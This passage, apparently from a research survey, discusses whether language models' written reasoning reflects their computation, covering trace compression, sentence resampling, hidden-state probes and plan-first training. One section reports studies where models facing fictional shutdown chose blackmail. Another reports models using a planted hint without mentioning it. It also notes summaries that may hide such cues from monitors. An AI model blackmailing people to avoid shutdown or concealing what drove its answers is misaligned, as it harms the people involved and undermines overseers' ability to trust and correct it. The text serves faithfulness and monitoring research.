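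Suppose that the original trace for Carmen's puzzles contains both the two products and the shortcut 14 × 5, and that activation patching has shown that the answer depends on the 14. One compressed version keeps the two products and their sum, and the other keeps only the shortcut. Both make 70 nearly certain, so $S_{\text{ans}}$ is about −0.01 for each. Using the two products is the more usual way to solve such a problem, so let $S_{\text{think}}$ be −0.3 for that version and −0.6 for the shortcut. The totals are −0.37 and −0.73, so training favours the version with the two products, even though it leaves out the calculation the model relied on.

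The reward works well for producing training data, which is what Hu and colleagues designed it for. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 53.5% across the five test sets when trained on traces compressed by ConMax, compared with 38.1% when trained on traces that a model had only been prompted to compress. Dropping the validity score lowered accuracy by about two points. Adding an explicit reward for brevity lowered accuracy slightly and hardly shortened the traces.

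The compressor is also instructed to keep corrections and explorations, and to write in the first person with phrases such as "Ok, so I need to". The result reads like someone thinking aloud, even though a second model wrote it with the finished solution in its input. A hesitant or exploratory tone in such a text is a matter of style, so readers can't infer from it when the original model was unsure.

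### Replay and the wrong route

The answer score in ConMax is a form of replay that measures how probable the answer becomes when a model is given the compressed trace. A high score shows that the compressed trace is sufficient for that model, but some of the deleted text may still have helped the model find the steps that remain.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) analyse a real trace that illustrates the problem. The model is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which suggests 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 and its leading zero isn't counted.

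DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B first got 20. It proposed a recheck in sentence 12 of its trace and began converting the number to decimal in sentence 13. The conversion gave 419,430, which has $\lfloor \log_2 419{,}430 \rfloor + 1 = 19$ bits. The model then pointed out the mismatch between 19 and 20, checked both conversions again, and finally explained that leading zeros do not count.

A compressor that keeps only the correct route might return this:

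$$66666_{16} = 419{,}430, \qquad \lfloor \log_2 419{,}430 \rfloor + 1 = 19$$

Given those two equations, the model would almost certainly answer 19. If someone changed the 19 in the text to 21 and the model then answered 21, that would show it uses the compressed trace when it has one. Neither result would show how the model first reached 19.

Replay measures $P(19 \mid Q, R)$, the probability that the model answers 19 given the question $Q$ and the right route $R$. The wrong route $W$ helped if $P(R \mid Q, W)$ is higher than $P(R \mid Q)$, but replay measures neither because the researcher supplies $R$. For example, a model might find the right route in 30% of runs from the question alone, but in 80% of runs after it has written 20 and doubted it. With $R$ in the input, it might answer 19 in 99% of runs with or without $W$. A researcher who saw only the two 99% figures would conclude that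 the wrong route was useless, although it had raised the chance of finding the right one by 50 percentage points.

Those percentages are invented, and the wrong route did more harm in the real trace. When Bogdan and colleagues restarted the model from successive points, its expected accuracy fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, while it was pursuing 20, and rose sharply at sentence 13. But the detour seems to have been useful later. Blocking attention to sentence 12 had a marked effect on the sentences that noted the disagreement and explained it, which suggests that the abandoned answer gave the model something to check 19 against. A model that had gone straight to the decimal conversion might never have checked its result.

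The compressed version is also a poor record, because it presents a direct solution and leaves out the model's self-correction. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves only 25% to 75% of the time, and the two equations give no sign that this was one of them.

### Which sentences change the outcome

To find out what a sentence contributed, a researcher can remove it and let the model carry on writing. Bogdan and colleagues did this for ten difficult mathematics problems, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. For each sentence $S_i$, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote that sentence afresh. They then discarded replacements $T_i$ that meant much the same as the original, and compared the answers:

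$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer when the sentence stays, and $A'$ is the final answer when a different sentence replaces it. If 90% of the runs with the sentence end in 19 and the rest in 20, but only 40% of the runs without it end in 19 and the rest in 20, the sentence's importance is about 0.75. A sentence has an importance of 0 if replacing it doesn't change how often each answer occurs.

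They also tried an older measure, which interrupts the trace after each sentence and forces the model to answer. Calculations mattered most under forced answers, while plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking, mattered most when the model could continue, as in resampling. Some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, and these gave results similar to resampling, attending mostly to plans, doubts and checks and little to calculations. Sentence by sentence, though, this attention agreed only weakly with the resampling effects, with a rank correlation of 0.22.

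Set beside the compressors, the results look like this:

| Method | What happens to the text | What ranks highest |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | A separate classifier scores each token | Numbers and equations |
| Singh and Hakkani-Tür | Deletes a token and keeps the rest fixed | Equations and symbols |
| Bogdan and colleagues, forced answer | Stops the trace and demands an answer | Calculations |
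| Bogdan and colleagues, resampling | Replaces a sentence and lets the model continue | Plans, doubts and backtracking |

The methods in the first three rows give the model no chance to rewrite what was deleted. If a researcher deletes "5 × 8 = 40" from Carmen's trace and demands an answer immediately, the model may fail. If the model can keep writing, it will probably work out the 40 again, so the line scores low even though the answer needs the number. A plan scores high because it determines which calculations the model writes next. A compressor that keeps the equations and drops the plan can therefore produce a sufficient trace that lacks the step that most influenced the outcome.

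This comparison is only suggestive, because Singh and Hakkani-Tür ranked tokens in short, correct solutions, while Bogdan and colleagues ranked sentences in long traces from a single model on ten problems. None of these studies scored the same traces with both a compressor and resampling, which would be the obvious next experiment.

A weakness of resampling is that the model may make the deleted point later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled again from wherever a sentence with a similar meaning reappeared, and repeated this until none did. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds this took. They then measured the sentence's effect using only runs in which its content never reappeared.

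The main test used a fictional scenario, adapted from Anthropic's research, in which an AI assistant learns that a company is about to shut it down and that the executive responsible is having an affair. It covered 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four models. Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them had almost no effect on the decision (0.001 to 0.003 on the same kind of scale). Removing plans had a larger effect. After only one round, all types of sentence had looked about equally important.

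A person summarising one of these traces would very likely keep the survival statement because it looks like a motive, but the evidence suggests the model would usually have made the same choice without it. Macar and colleagues note that they examined only text, so they cannot tell from this result whether something like self-preservation operates in the hidden states.

Statements of the conclusion are misleading in a similar way. When Qwen3-8B judged job applications, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" went with a rejection 99% of the time, but its own effect was very small because the earlier text had already determined the decision. A compressor rewarded for making the answer predictable would likely keep that sentence.

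The same work raises a doubt about replaying any text that the model did not write, which includes every compressed trace. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect, while sentences that the model could have produced at that point reduced the blackmail rate by as much as 100%. The model continued as if the insertion were absent after 24.5% of the handwritten sentences and 11.4% of its own. On mathematics problems, it did so after 9.2% of the handwritten sentences and 32.3% of its own. A replay can therefore understate how much a model depends on its reasoning, and no standard adjustment can correct for this because the amount varies with the task.

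### Influences that no single sentence carries

People who use compressors and importance scores assume that the influential parts of a trace can be picked out. Macar and colleagues found a case where this wasn't possible. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong option, and selected 40 traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then put the opening sentences of each trace into a prompt without the hint, adding a few more sentences each time, and let the model finish.

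Moving more of the trace made the model give the hinted answer more often. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The hint seems to have biased many small choices about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across the full set of traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

Compressing one of these traces cannot restore the missing hint, and it may remove the remaining evidence that the model used it. A researcher could compare many full traces produced with and without the hint and notice that the model backtracked less often with it. That difference would no longer be visible if a compressor had already removed the backtracking from every trace.

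### Does compressibility show wasted work?

In *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently*, Khullar and Panda accept that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer. But they say traces are "not a faithful picture of the minimal computation required to solve a task", since they can be compressed or restructured.

Counting the binary digits of the base-16 number 66666 takes one line, 3 + 4 × 4 = 19, and the model wrote more than 60 sentences. The task didn't require most of them, but a faithful trace may still need them, because it has to include any detours the model took.

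Compression also happens after the model has found the answer. Checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, but finding the two factors takes a search. Reducing the trace of that search to that one line shows how little a reader needs to check the answer, but it doesn't show that the model could have found the factors with less work.

To show that a shorter trace is enough, a model has to start from the question alone and do as well with less text. The Qwen models trained on ConMax's output come close, which is good evidence that a model with suitable weights can reach the answer with a shorter trace. It is much weaker evidence that the DeepSeek model that wrote the original traces could do the same, because that model never had to work with less text. Token counts also measure only the length of the text, so we could not infer the minimum computation from even the shortest trace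 that works.

### Summaries shown to users

Most people who read a commercial model's reasoning see a summary of it. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it withheld the raw traces from users and showed them a model-written summary. Anthropic's 2025 developer documentation for its Claude 4 models described a similar arrangement, in which the summary came from a different model than the answer did. These arrangements can change with each new product. The information bound applies whenever a separate model writes the summary and is given only the question and the trace.

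None of the studies in this section measured how much a company's summary leaves out. A developer could measure this with a hint test, by planting a cue in 100 questions where it changes the answer and having a monitor look for the cue in both the full traces and the summaries. If the monitor found it in 80 of the traces and 50 of the summaries, summarising would have hidden 30 disclosures. The same comparison would show how often a summary turns a corrected mistake into a direct solution. Only someone with access to the withheld traces can run this test on a commercial product. Outsiders can run it on an open model with their own summariser, but the result might not carry over to the one a company uses.

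## Written steps checked against hidden states

A compressor works only from what a model wrote. Researchers who can run the model themselves can also read its hidden states and check whether it had already settled on an answer when it wrote a given line. If the hidden states already encode Carmen's 70 while the model is still writing the step that multiplies 10 by 3, the text is a doubtful record of when the answer was formed. These readings can show that an answer is encoded and when, but finding out whether the model used the text takes an intervention.

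### Reading the answer at each step

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares written steps with hidden states in nine open models on seven sets of reasoning problems. A program splits each trace into steps at line breaks, words such as "therefore" and the ends of sentences. On 350 traces that people had also split, its step count was within one of theirs 91% of the time. At the end of each step, the researchers use vocabulary projection to find the probability of the correct answer, and count the model as committed if it is above 0.3. They also check whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far. Their main score is the share of steps at which the two checks agree.

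With invented probabilities, Carmen's trace might look like this:

| Step | Probability of 70 | Committed? | 70 in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are two kinds of puzzle" | 0.05 | No | No |
| 10 × 3 = 30 | 0.40 | Yes | No |
| 5 × 8 = 40 | 0.85 | Yes | No |
| 30 + 40 = 70 | 0.99 | Yes | Yes |

The checks agree at two of the four steps, so the agreement score is 0.5. The hidden answer appears two steps before the written one. Across all models and problem sets, the average score was 0.619. Scores ranged from 0.044 for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a planning task, to 0.916 for a small DeepSeek model on MMLU-Pro.

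The method looks for the correct answer, which may differ from the model's answer. If the model settled on the wrong answer 75 at once and wrote it only in the last line, neither check would find the correct answer at any step, and the agreement would be perfect. Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.779 on GPQA-Diamond, although in a separate test on 40 of those questions it got none right at its first attempt. But for Llama and one other model, agreement was higher on problems they answered correctly, so wrong answers are probably not the main source of high scores.

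Li, Yang and colleagues compared their vocabulary projection readings with two other methods. The tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction at each layer, gave the same yes-or-no result at least 99.2% of the time in four combinations of model and problem set. Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and uses the model's output to read its content, agreed about 75% of the time. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the answer and vocabulary projection missed it. Vocabulary projection therefore seems more likely to detect an answer late than to detect one that isn't there.

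In one example, the measured probability certainly lagged behind the written reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B made the real inference when it wrote an inequality with 16 on the right-hand side, but the measured probability of 16 was still 0.00. The probability reached 1.00 in the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum value was 16.

### What the mismatches consist of

The researchers sorted 168,302 detected mismatches into five overlapping types:

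| Type | What the detector looks for | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The checks disagree and the probability has moved by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability jumps but the text has not newly reached the answer | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The checks disagree with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | The checks disagree for several steps, then agree without a written correction | 5.2% |
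| Premature convergence | Commitment comes at least two steps before the written answer | 1.4% |

Li, Yang and colleagues interpret confabulated steps as text the model wrote after it had settled on an answer. But the detector would also count a step as confabulated if the checks disagreed because the answer was already in the text while its measured probability stayed low. An estimated 85% of confabulated steps came from traces without premature convergence. The paper uses this figure to show that confabulation and premature convergence are distinct, but the figure also leaves open how many of these steps the model wrote after settling on an answer.

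In a closer look at 1,704 confabulated steps, the correct answer had an average probability of 0.85, which fits the paper's interpretation for that sample. The model's preferred answer never changed during these steps. The paper takes this as evidence that the steps were empty, but the selection rule nearly guarantees this result. If the model checked its sum and found a mistake, the probability would move and the step would no longer count as confabulated. A step whose check found nothing wrong could still count, because the probability would stay flat, even though the check might have caught an error.

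The matched comparison pairs Qwen2.5 models at three sizes with versions that DeepSeek trained further to reason like its large model R1. This training changed average agreement by −0.005 at 7 billion parameters, +0.056 at 14 billion and −0.106 at 32 billion. Without MMLU-Pro, the change at 32 billion is only −0.012. The original Qwen2.5 models scored 0.895, 0.193 and 0.897 on MMLU-Pro, from smallest to largest, which looks more like a quirk of the measurement than a difference in reasoning.

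In the 32-billion-parameter model, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of detected mismatches, while contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. So training can change the kind of mismatch between a trace and the hidden states without much change in how often mismatches occur. A monitor designed to spot padding might miss a trace that supports one answer while the hidden states favour another.

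### Answers that are readable before the reasoning begins

A model may have an answer before it writes a word. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for one at the last token before the trace in five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions. The probe takes the average hidden state before a "yes", $\mu_{\text{yes}}$, and subtracts the average before a "no":

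$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

The more closely a new hidden state lines up with $w$, the more strongly the probe predicts "yes". Its score, the AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B:

| Task | AUC before the trace | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.999 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
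| Judging social behaviour | 0.996 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Judging claims about sport | 0.956 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The answer was least readable on logical deduction, the task where writing helped most. The other four models' AUCs on this task were only 0.69 to 0.78.

Much larger models show a similar pattern. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS 120B. As each trace progressed, they used a probe to predict the model's final answer from the hidden states so far, forced the model to answer without reasoning further, and had a separate model check whether the text had indicated an answer yet. Probes that read a single token did little better than chance, so they used one that learns which tokens in the trace to weight most heavily.

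On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, long before the text revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually. The researchers measured the difference in how the probe's and the text reader's accuracy rose over a trace. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it shrank much less on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, from 0.435 to 0.227.

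Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, Boppana and colleagues could read the answer early in the trace for the largest DeepSeek model, but the probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter version started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. As models improve, they may therefore write more of their reasoning after an answer is available.

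ProsQA doesn't fit this pattern. Five models got almost none of its problems right without a trace and over 94% right with one, so it should count as hard. Yet their agreement scores were all below 0.35, and in one trace DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer a probability above 0.8 after the first step. If the model had a usable answer by then, it is odd that models do so badly without a trace. The first step may contain more of the reasoning than it seems to, or the reading may pick up the answer's words for some other reason. ProsQA also accounts for the finding that agreement is lowest where traces help most. Across 35 combinations of model and task, the correlation between agreement and the benefit of a trace is −0.42, but it is +0.09 without ProsQA.

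### From reading to causing

Cox and colleagues tested whether their probe's direction affects the answer by adding multiples of $w$ to the hidden states while the model wrote its trace. This flipped correct answers more often than adding an equally large vector in a random direction. In one case the steered model wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and drew the wrong conclusion from it. Steering a model's hidden states towards an answer can thus make it write false reasoning that supports that answer.

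The researchers changed the hidden state at every token after the prompt, so their result shows that the direction matters while the model is writing. It does not show that the state before the first word had already fixed the answer. Patching only the last prompt token would test that more directly. The researchers also tried a reasoning model, which rarely changed its answer under either kind of intervention.

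In another experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the words of one confabulated step with words from another trace and let the model answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, compared with about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random step. On PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, replacing the supposedly confabulated step lowered accuracy by 8.8 points, so the models did use that step there.

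Their truncation test is harder to interpret. Cutting a trace at a confabulated step gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting at a random step. But they chose the confabulated step where the correct answer was most probable, and a random cut will more often come before the model has found the answer. The advantage over a cut one or two steps away was 2.8 points, and there was no advantage on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond.

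Mouseli and Moayedi replace all of a model's current reasoning and hold everything before it fixed. Their model manages files, and they make two copies of a history that differ only in whether one file starts out locked. The model writes its reasoning for each copy, and then they give each copy the reasoning written for the other. When the file was locked, Qwen3-8B never moved it after its own reasoning, but did so in 43 of 114 pairs after the swapped reasoning. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed altered the decision to move the file in at most two pairs.

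This is strong evidence that the model used the trace. Editing only the statements about locks changed the action in just one pair, so the model seems to follow the trace's plan more than the individual facts in it. The result held for Qwen3-8B when the lock had changed since the start, but not for Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely moved the file in that situation regardless of its reasoning.

The swap doesn't show where the plan came from. A model could select a move in its hidden states, write it down and then act on what it wrote. The trace would affect the model's action without recording how the model selected the move.

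In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) edited a reasoning trace and measured the effect on the model's hidden states. Qwen3-4B had to decide whether to make a requested playlist. They found a direction in its hidden states that separated unsafe requests from safe ones. They then inserted a flawed step halfway through the trace, let the model continue, and measured how closely the average hidden state at each step matched that direction. In the cases they call hard, the edit changed the match for many steps. In the easy cases, such as a request for a pub-crawl playlist, the match soon returned to its earlier course.

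"Hard" here means that the inserted step changed the model's decision, so a lasting change in the hidden states is less surprising. If the model goes on to refuse a request, it will probably write about harm, and the hidden states at those words will reflect their meaning. The lasting change is therefore consistent with the model using the trace, but the changed decision had already provided most of the evidence for that. The study covers one small model, and few examples of unsafe requests passed its filters.

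### Comparing internal and written trajectories

Most of these readings are used to find a single answer. Two studies from 2026 try to compare how the whole trace develops with how the hidden states develop.

Vocabulary projection skips the layers between a middle hidden state and the output. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates what those layers would do. It averages over ordinary text how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ affects the last layer, $L$, at that position and every later one:

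$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The lens multiplies a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual output step. At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a direction that makes the model more likely to write it, now or later. These directions make up *J-space*. J-space covers only content that the model could put into words, and like vocabulary projection, it can miss results that take several tokens to write. Because the lens is an average, it may also misrepresent a computation that occurs in only a few contexts.

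Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, divided traces into phases and mapped each phase's hidden states and written words into J-space. On TruthfulQA questions, the internal and written trajectories were more alike for traces labelled faithful than for unfaithful ones, especially near the end.

Their detector is a simple classifier that uses only the hidden states, specifically which tokens' directions are active, in which layers and phases, and how they change. Averaged over five sets of traces, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.749 on Qwen3, where 0.5 is guessing. The best competing method reached 0.655, and a language model that judged the text averaged 0.575. On a set of very hard biology questions, a version of the detector scored only 0.603.

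These scores measure agreement with the faithfulness labels in two benchmarks. FaithCoT-Bench, which supplied four of the five sets, bases its labels on observable signs of unfaithfulness, not on knowledge of the computation. The detector may also respond partly to writing style, since the hidden states at written words reflect it. Wang and colleagues compared faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question, which removes differences in topic but not in style.

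Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to trace the computation behind each sentence. They use circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with a simpler stand-in made of features that are easier to interpret. The contribution of a feature $s$ to a later feature or output $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t},$$

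where $a_s$ is how active the feature is and $w_{s \to t}$ is how strongly it influences the target. For "5 × 8 = 40", the resulting graph might run from features active at 5 and 8 to the output 40.

Tracing every token of a long trace would take too much computing power, so the method picks a few tokens per sentence, favouring those where the model was uncertain and where a different token would change what follows. A neural network compresses each sentence's graph into a vector. The program then links the vectors into a graph of the whole trace and builds a second graph from the written sentences. The more the two graphs differ, the lower the trace's faithfulness score. Shen and colleagues report that their method got the best results of those they compared on four sets from FaithCoT-Bench.

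The graph for the written sentences comes from the model's hidden states at a middle layer, so the comparison is between two summaries of the same model's activity. Also, each circuit explains how the model wrote a particular token, so it could correctly show how the model produced "5 × 8 = 40" without showing whether the final 70 depended on that line.

### When an early answer says little about the later text

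Boppana and colleagues have good evidence that much of the reasoning text in their tests was unnecessary. Stopping as soon as the probe predicted an answer with high confidence saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. These results are averages, so finding 70 with a probe before Carmen's first multiplication is weaker evidence that the written sums in that one trace were unnecessary.

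An early answer may be tentative. Suppose the correct answer is 70, and a model initially leans towards 70 in 80 of 100 runs and towards 75 in the other 20. Writing out the sums then corrects 15 of the 20 wrong runs. A probe that detects the early lean could predict the final answer in 85 runs before the first line is written, yet the writing raised accuracy from 80% to 95%. Some changes of mind in the written reasoning do seem to be real. Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, although the shift did not reliably occur at the same point as the change in the text.

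An answer can also be readable without guiding what the model does. Even without reasoning, Qwen3-8B could tell almost perfectly whether a file was locked when its lock had not changed (AUC 0.99). Yet Mouseli and Moayedi found that 106 of the 112 forbidden log-file moves it made without reasoning involved locked files whose lock had not changed. Activation patching showed that its answer about the lock and its choice of action depended mostly on different parts of the prompt.

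Later text can also override an early answer. In the anachronism task, Cox and colleagues could read the answer before the trace with an AUC of at least 0.988 in every model. When they gave the models a trace with a planted mistake, more than half of the previously correct answers flipped. Replacing the trace with dots flipped at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But on claims about sport it flipped 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers, even though the AUC before the trace was 0.956. The strangeness of the dots may explain part of that, but a model evidently can still need the trace even when its answer is highly readable beforehand.

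A model that settles firmly on an answer early may have reached it by the steps it later wrote or by a shortcut such as 14 × 5. To find out which, a researcher has to look for the intermediate numbers in the hidden states, as Dilgren and Wiegreffe did with latent tokens.

### What carries over to short traces

None of the seven studies trained a model to write briefly or examined a compressed trace, but some traces were short. Cox and colleagues used models not trained for long reasoning, and Li, Yang and colleagues list between two and eight steps for their problem sets, although one DeepSeek trace had more than 30. The clearest evidence that a model wrote text after an answer was available comes from large reasoning models with long traces.

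Those findings apply to a directly generated short trace only if training for brevity leaves the proportion of unnecessary text unchanged. This is unlikely, because text written after the model has firmly committed to an answer should be among the first things a length penalty removes. A short trace might then contain less padding than a long one, even if more of the computation happens outside the text. Alternatively, training might make the model commit earlier and leave the share of padding unchanged.

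The measurements would also need to be finer for short traces. In a three-line trace, a single mismatch changes the agreement score by a third, and a one-line trace has no step boundary before the answer. A researcher would have to read the hidden states at individual tokens or at the end of the prompt.

The relevant hidden states for a compressed trace are those from the run that produced the original trace. Giving the model only the compressed line "30 + 40 = 70" produces hidden states from a different run, in which the model is reading text it didn't write. To check the line, a researcher has to find where it appeared in the original trace and read the hidden states there. This is simple if the compressor only deleted text. If it rewrote the reasoning, a sentence in the compressed trace may correspond to several places in the original, or to none.

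## Short written plans and planning inside the model

Most of the readings in the last section looked for an answer. A plan is harder to find because it concerns how a model will proceed. Researchers use the word "plan" for three different things. A *written plan* is one the model writes before doing any sums, such as "time per type, then add" for Carmen's puzzles. An *internal plan* would be something already in the model's hidden states at that point that later makes it multiply minutes by puzzles for each type. An *inferred plan* is a reader's description of the finished sums, which could also be "time per type, then add". A reader can infer a tidy plan even when the model worked out each line as it came, without any plan.

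*Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (2025) uses inferred plans to grade solutions. A language model reads a problem with a worked solution and writes down the general approach without the mathematical details. A grader then checks whether another model's solution attempts that approach, and whether it does so without serious errors. This distinguishes choosing a bad approach from making mistakes in carrying it out, but a solution can match the approach even if the model never chose it in advance.

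### Training a model to write its plan first

Plan-first training often starts from plans inferred from existing solutions. In *Plan Then Action*, Dou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 problems with full solutions, had the large model Qwen3-235B summarise each solution as a plan, and put the plan before the solution. They then fine-tuned smaller models on these plan-and-solution texts. The smaller models learned to begin with the kind of plan that Qwen3-235B had written from a finished solution.

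Reinforcement learning comes next. For each question, the model samples several plans and then writes $z$ full solutions from each one. A plan's score $s_i$ is the share of its solutions whose answer $\hat y_{i,k}$ matches the correct answer $y$, and its reward depends on how that score compares with the scores of the other plans:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{z}\sum_{k=1}^{z} \mathbb{1}[\hat y_{i,k} = y], \qquad r(t_i) = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

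Suppose all four solutions from one plan for Carmen's puzzles give 70, but only two of the four from another plan do. The plans' scores are 1 and 0.5. If $\tau$ is 0.5, their rewards are about 0.73 and 0.27. The training program adds half of each plan's reward to the usual reward for a correct answer.

After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 58.5% on four mathematics test sets. It averaged 54.8% after GRPO, a standard method that here rewarded only correct answers. Without the plan reward, the average was 54.6%, so writing a plan made little difference unless training also rewarded good plans. The gain over GRPO was much smaller for the stronger Qwen3-8B (79.1% compared with 78.6%).

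The reward doesn't measure whether a solution follows its plan. If the model ignored its plans completely, differences between the plans' scores would be due to chance, so the gain suggests that the plans have some influence. But a plan could help by prompting more careful arithmetic, whatever method it proposes. Dou and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that links the reward to the mutual information between the model's answer and the correct one. This argument concerns accuracy and doesn't show how the model uses the plan.

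*Knowing What to Solve Before How* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) directly rewards agreement between the parts of a model's text. The model writes a "preplan" about the type of problem and its pitfalls, then a plan, then the solution. In one example, the model has to count the integer solutions to $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$ within a given range. It notes in its preplan that the equation should factor and that each factor gives a family of solutions. It then correctly counts 117, while a model that went straight to its plan chose a clumsier method and counted 84.

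A preplan could easily turn into a solution, so a rule-based filter scores each training example from 0 to 6 for signs of calculation in the preplan. It discards examples that score above 2, even if the answer is right. During reinforcement learning, a separate judge model scores how well the plan agrees with the preplan. This reward has a small weight. It compares two pieces of text, so a high score is not evidence that either one matches the hidden states.

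Plan-first training can shorten the whole response. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 1,470 tokens per problem after Wang and Zhang's training, compared with 3,020 after GRPO. But it averaged 9,970 when they trained it with Dou and colleagues' method, so a short plan at the start does not guarantee a short trace.

Models can also learn to plan from text written by other models. In *Plan Before Search* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Base learned to plan its searches through reinforcement learning alone, and other models then learned to do the same from its filtered transcripts. One version of *PLAN-TUNING* (2025) trains a model only to write plans, which a separate model without this training carries out. Information in the planner's hidden states can reach the second model only through the words of the plan.

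### How far ahead hidden states carry information

Several studies seem to show that models plan their reasoning before they write it. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ones. Pal and colleagues (2023) found that early hidden states contain information about later tokens. Dong and colleagues (2025) used early hidden states to predict reasoning steps and other features of the response, and Sheng and colleagues (2025) concluded that reasoning ability is largely pre-planned before generation starts. In other studies, researchers predicted the final answer from the beginning of the trace. For long problems, these findings are hard to reconcile with the serial-depth argument.

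To reconcile the two, Xu and colleagues trained a probe called Tele-Lens. They trained separate versions to predict each of the next eight tokens, the total length of the trace, and the final answer. The probe passes the hidden state at one token and one layer through a small trained network and, for most of these targets, then applies the model's own output step.

The researchers used 12 tasks. Three need an explicit series of steps. In Parity, the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. In Cycle, it must determine whether a path connects two points in a network, and in Subsum, it must find the last digit of the largest sum that can be made from part of a list. Five other tasks are mathematics and logic problems, and four mostly test knowledge or reading. The researchers tested Qwen3-32B as released and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they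 had trained on these tasks. The trained version's traces were only about a tenth as long.

On Parity, the probe could detect the answer only at the end of the count. In the specially trained model, it gave the correct answer a probability of 0.49 to 0.51 after each of the three digits before the last, and 0.97 after the last. In Qwen3-32B, the probability also jumped after the last digit, to 0.94.

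These figures are good evidence that the models did not represent the answer early, but they don't rule out an early plan. A model could be set from the start to go through the digits and keep a count without yet representing whether the total will be even. The other two probes come closer to testing for such a plan. In the specially trained model, the probe's top five predictions included the correct token more than half the time for the next two tokens, but accuracy fell for tokens further ahead. Accuracy fell later on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, where the traces follow a fixed pattern.

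Early hidden states predicted trace length well on Parity and Subsum, but in those tasks trace length grows with the length of the list in the question. Predictions were poor on Cycle, where trace length depends on how far apart the two points are. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models have a "myopic horizon" and mostly prepare the next local step.

On commonsense and general-knowledge questions, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace. Its best early prediction was nearly always less accurate than the answer the same model gave with no trace, so Xu and colleagues interpret the early prediction as reflecting a rough impression of the answer. This would explain the earlier findings if they came mainly from tasks where a rough impression is enough to answer correctly. It also fits Boppana and colleagues' finding that models commit early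 to an answer on recall questions.

Tele-Lens reads only one token position at a time, an approach that worked poorly for Boppana and colleagues. It could miss a plan spread over several positions, so the models may plan further ahead than its results show.

### When a hidden representation counts as a plan

Even a successful probe shows only that information about the future is encoded. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore define latent planning by what a representation causes. A model plans if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two conditions:

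- *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later.
- *Backward planning*: it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

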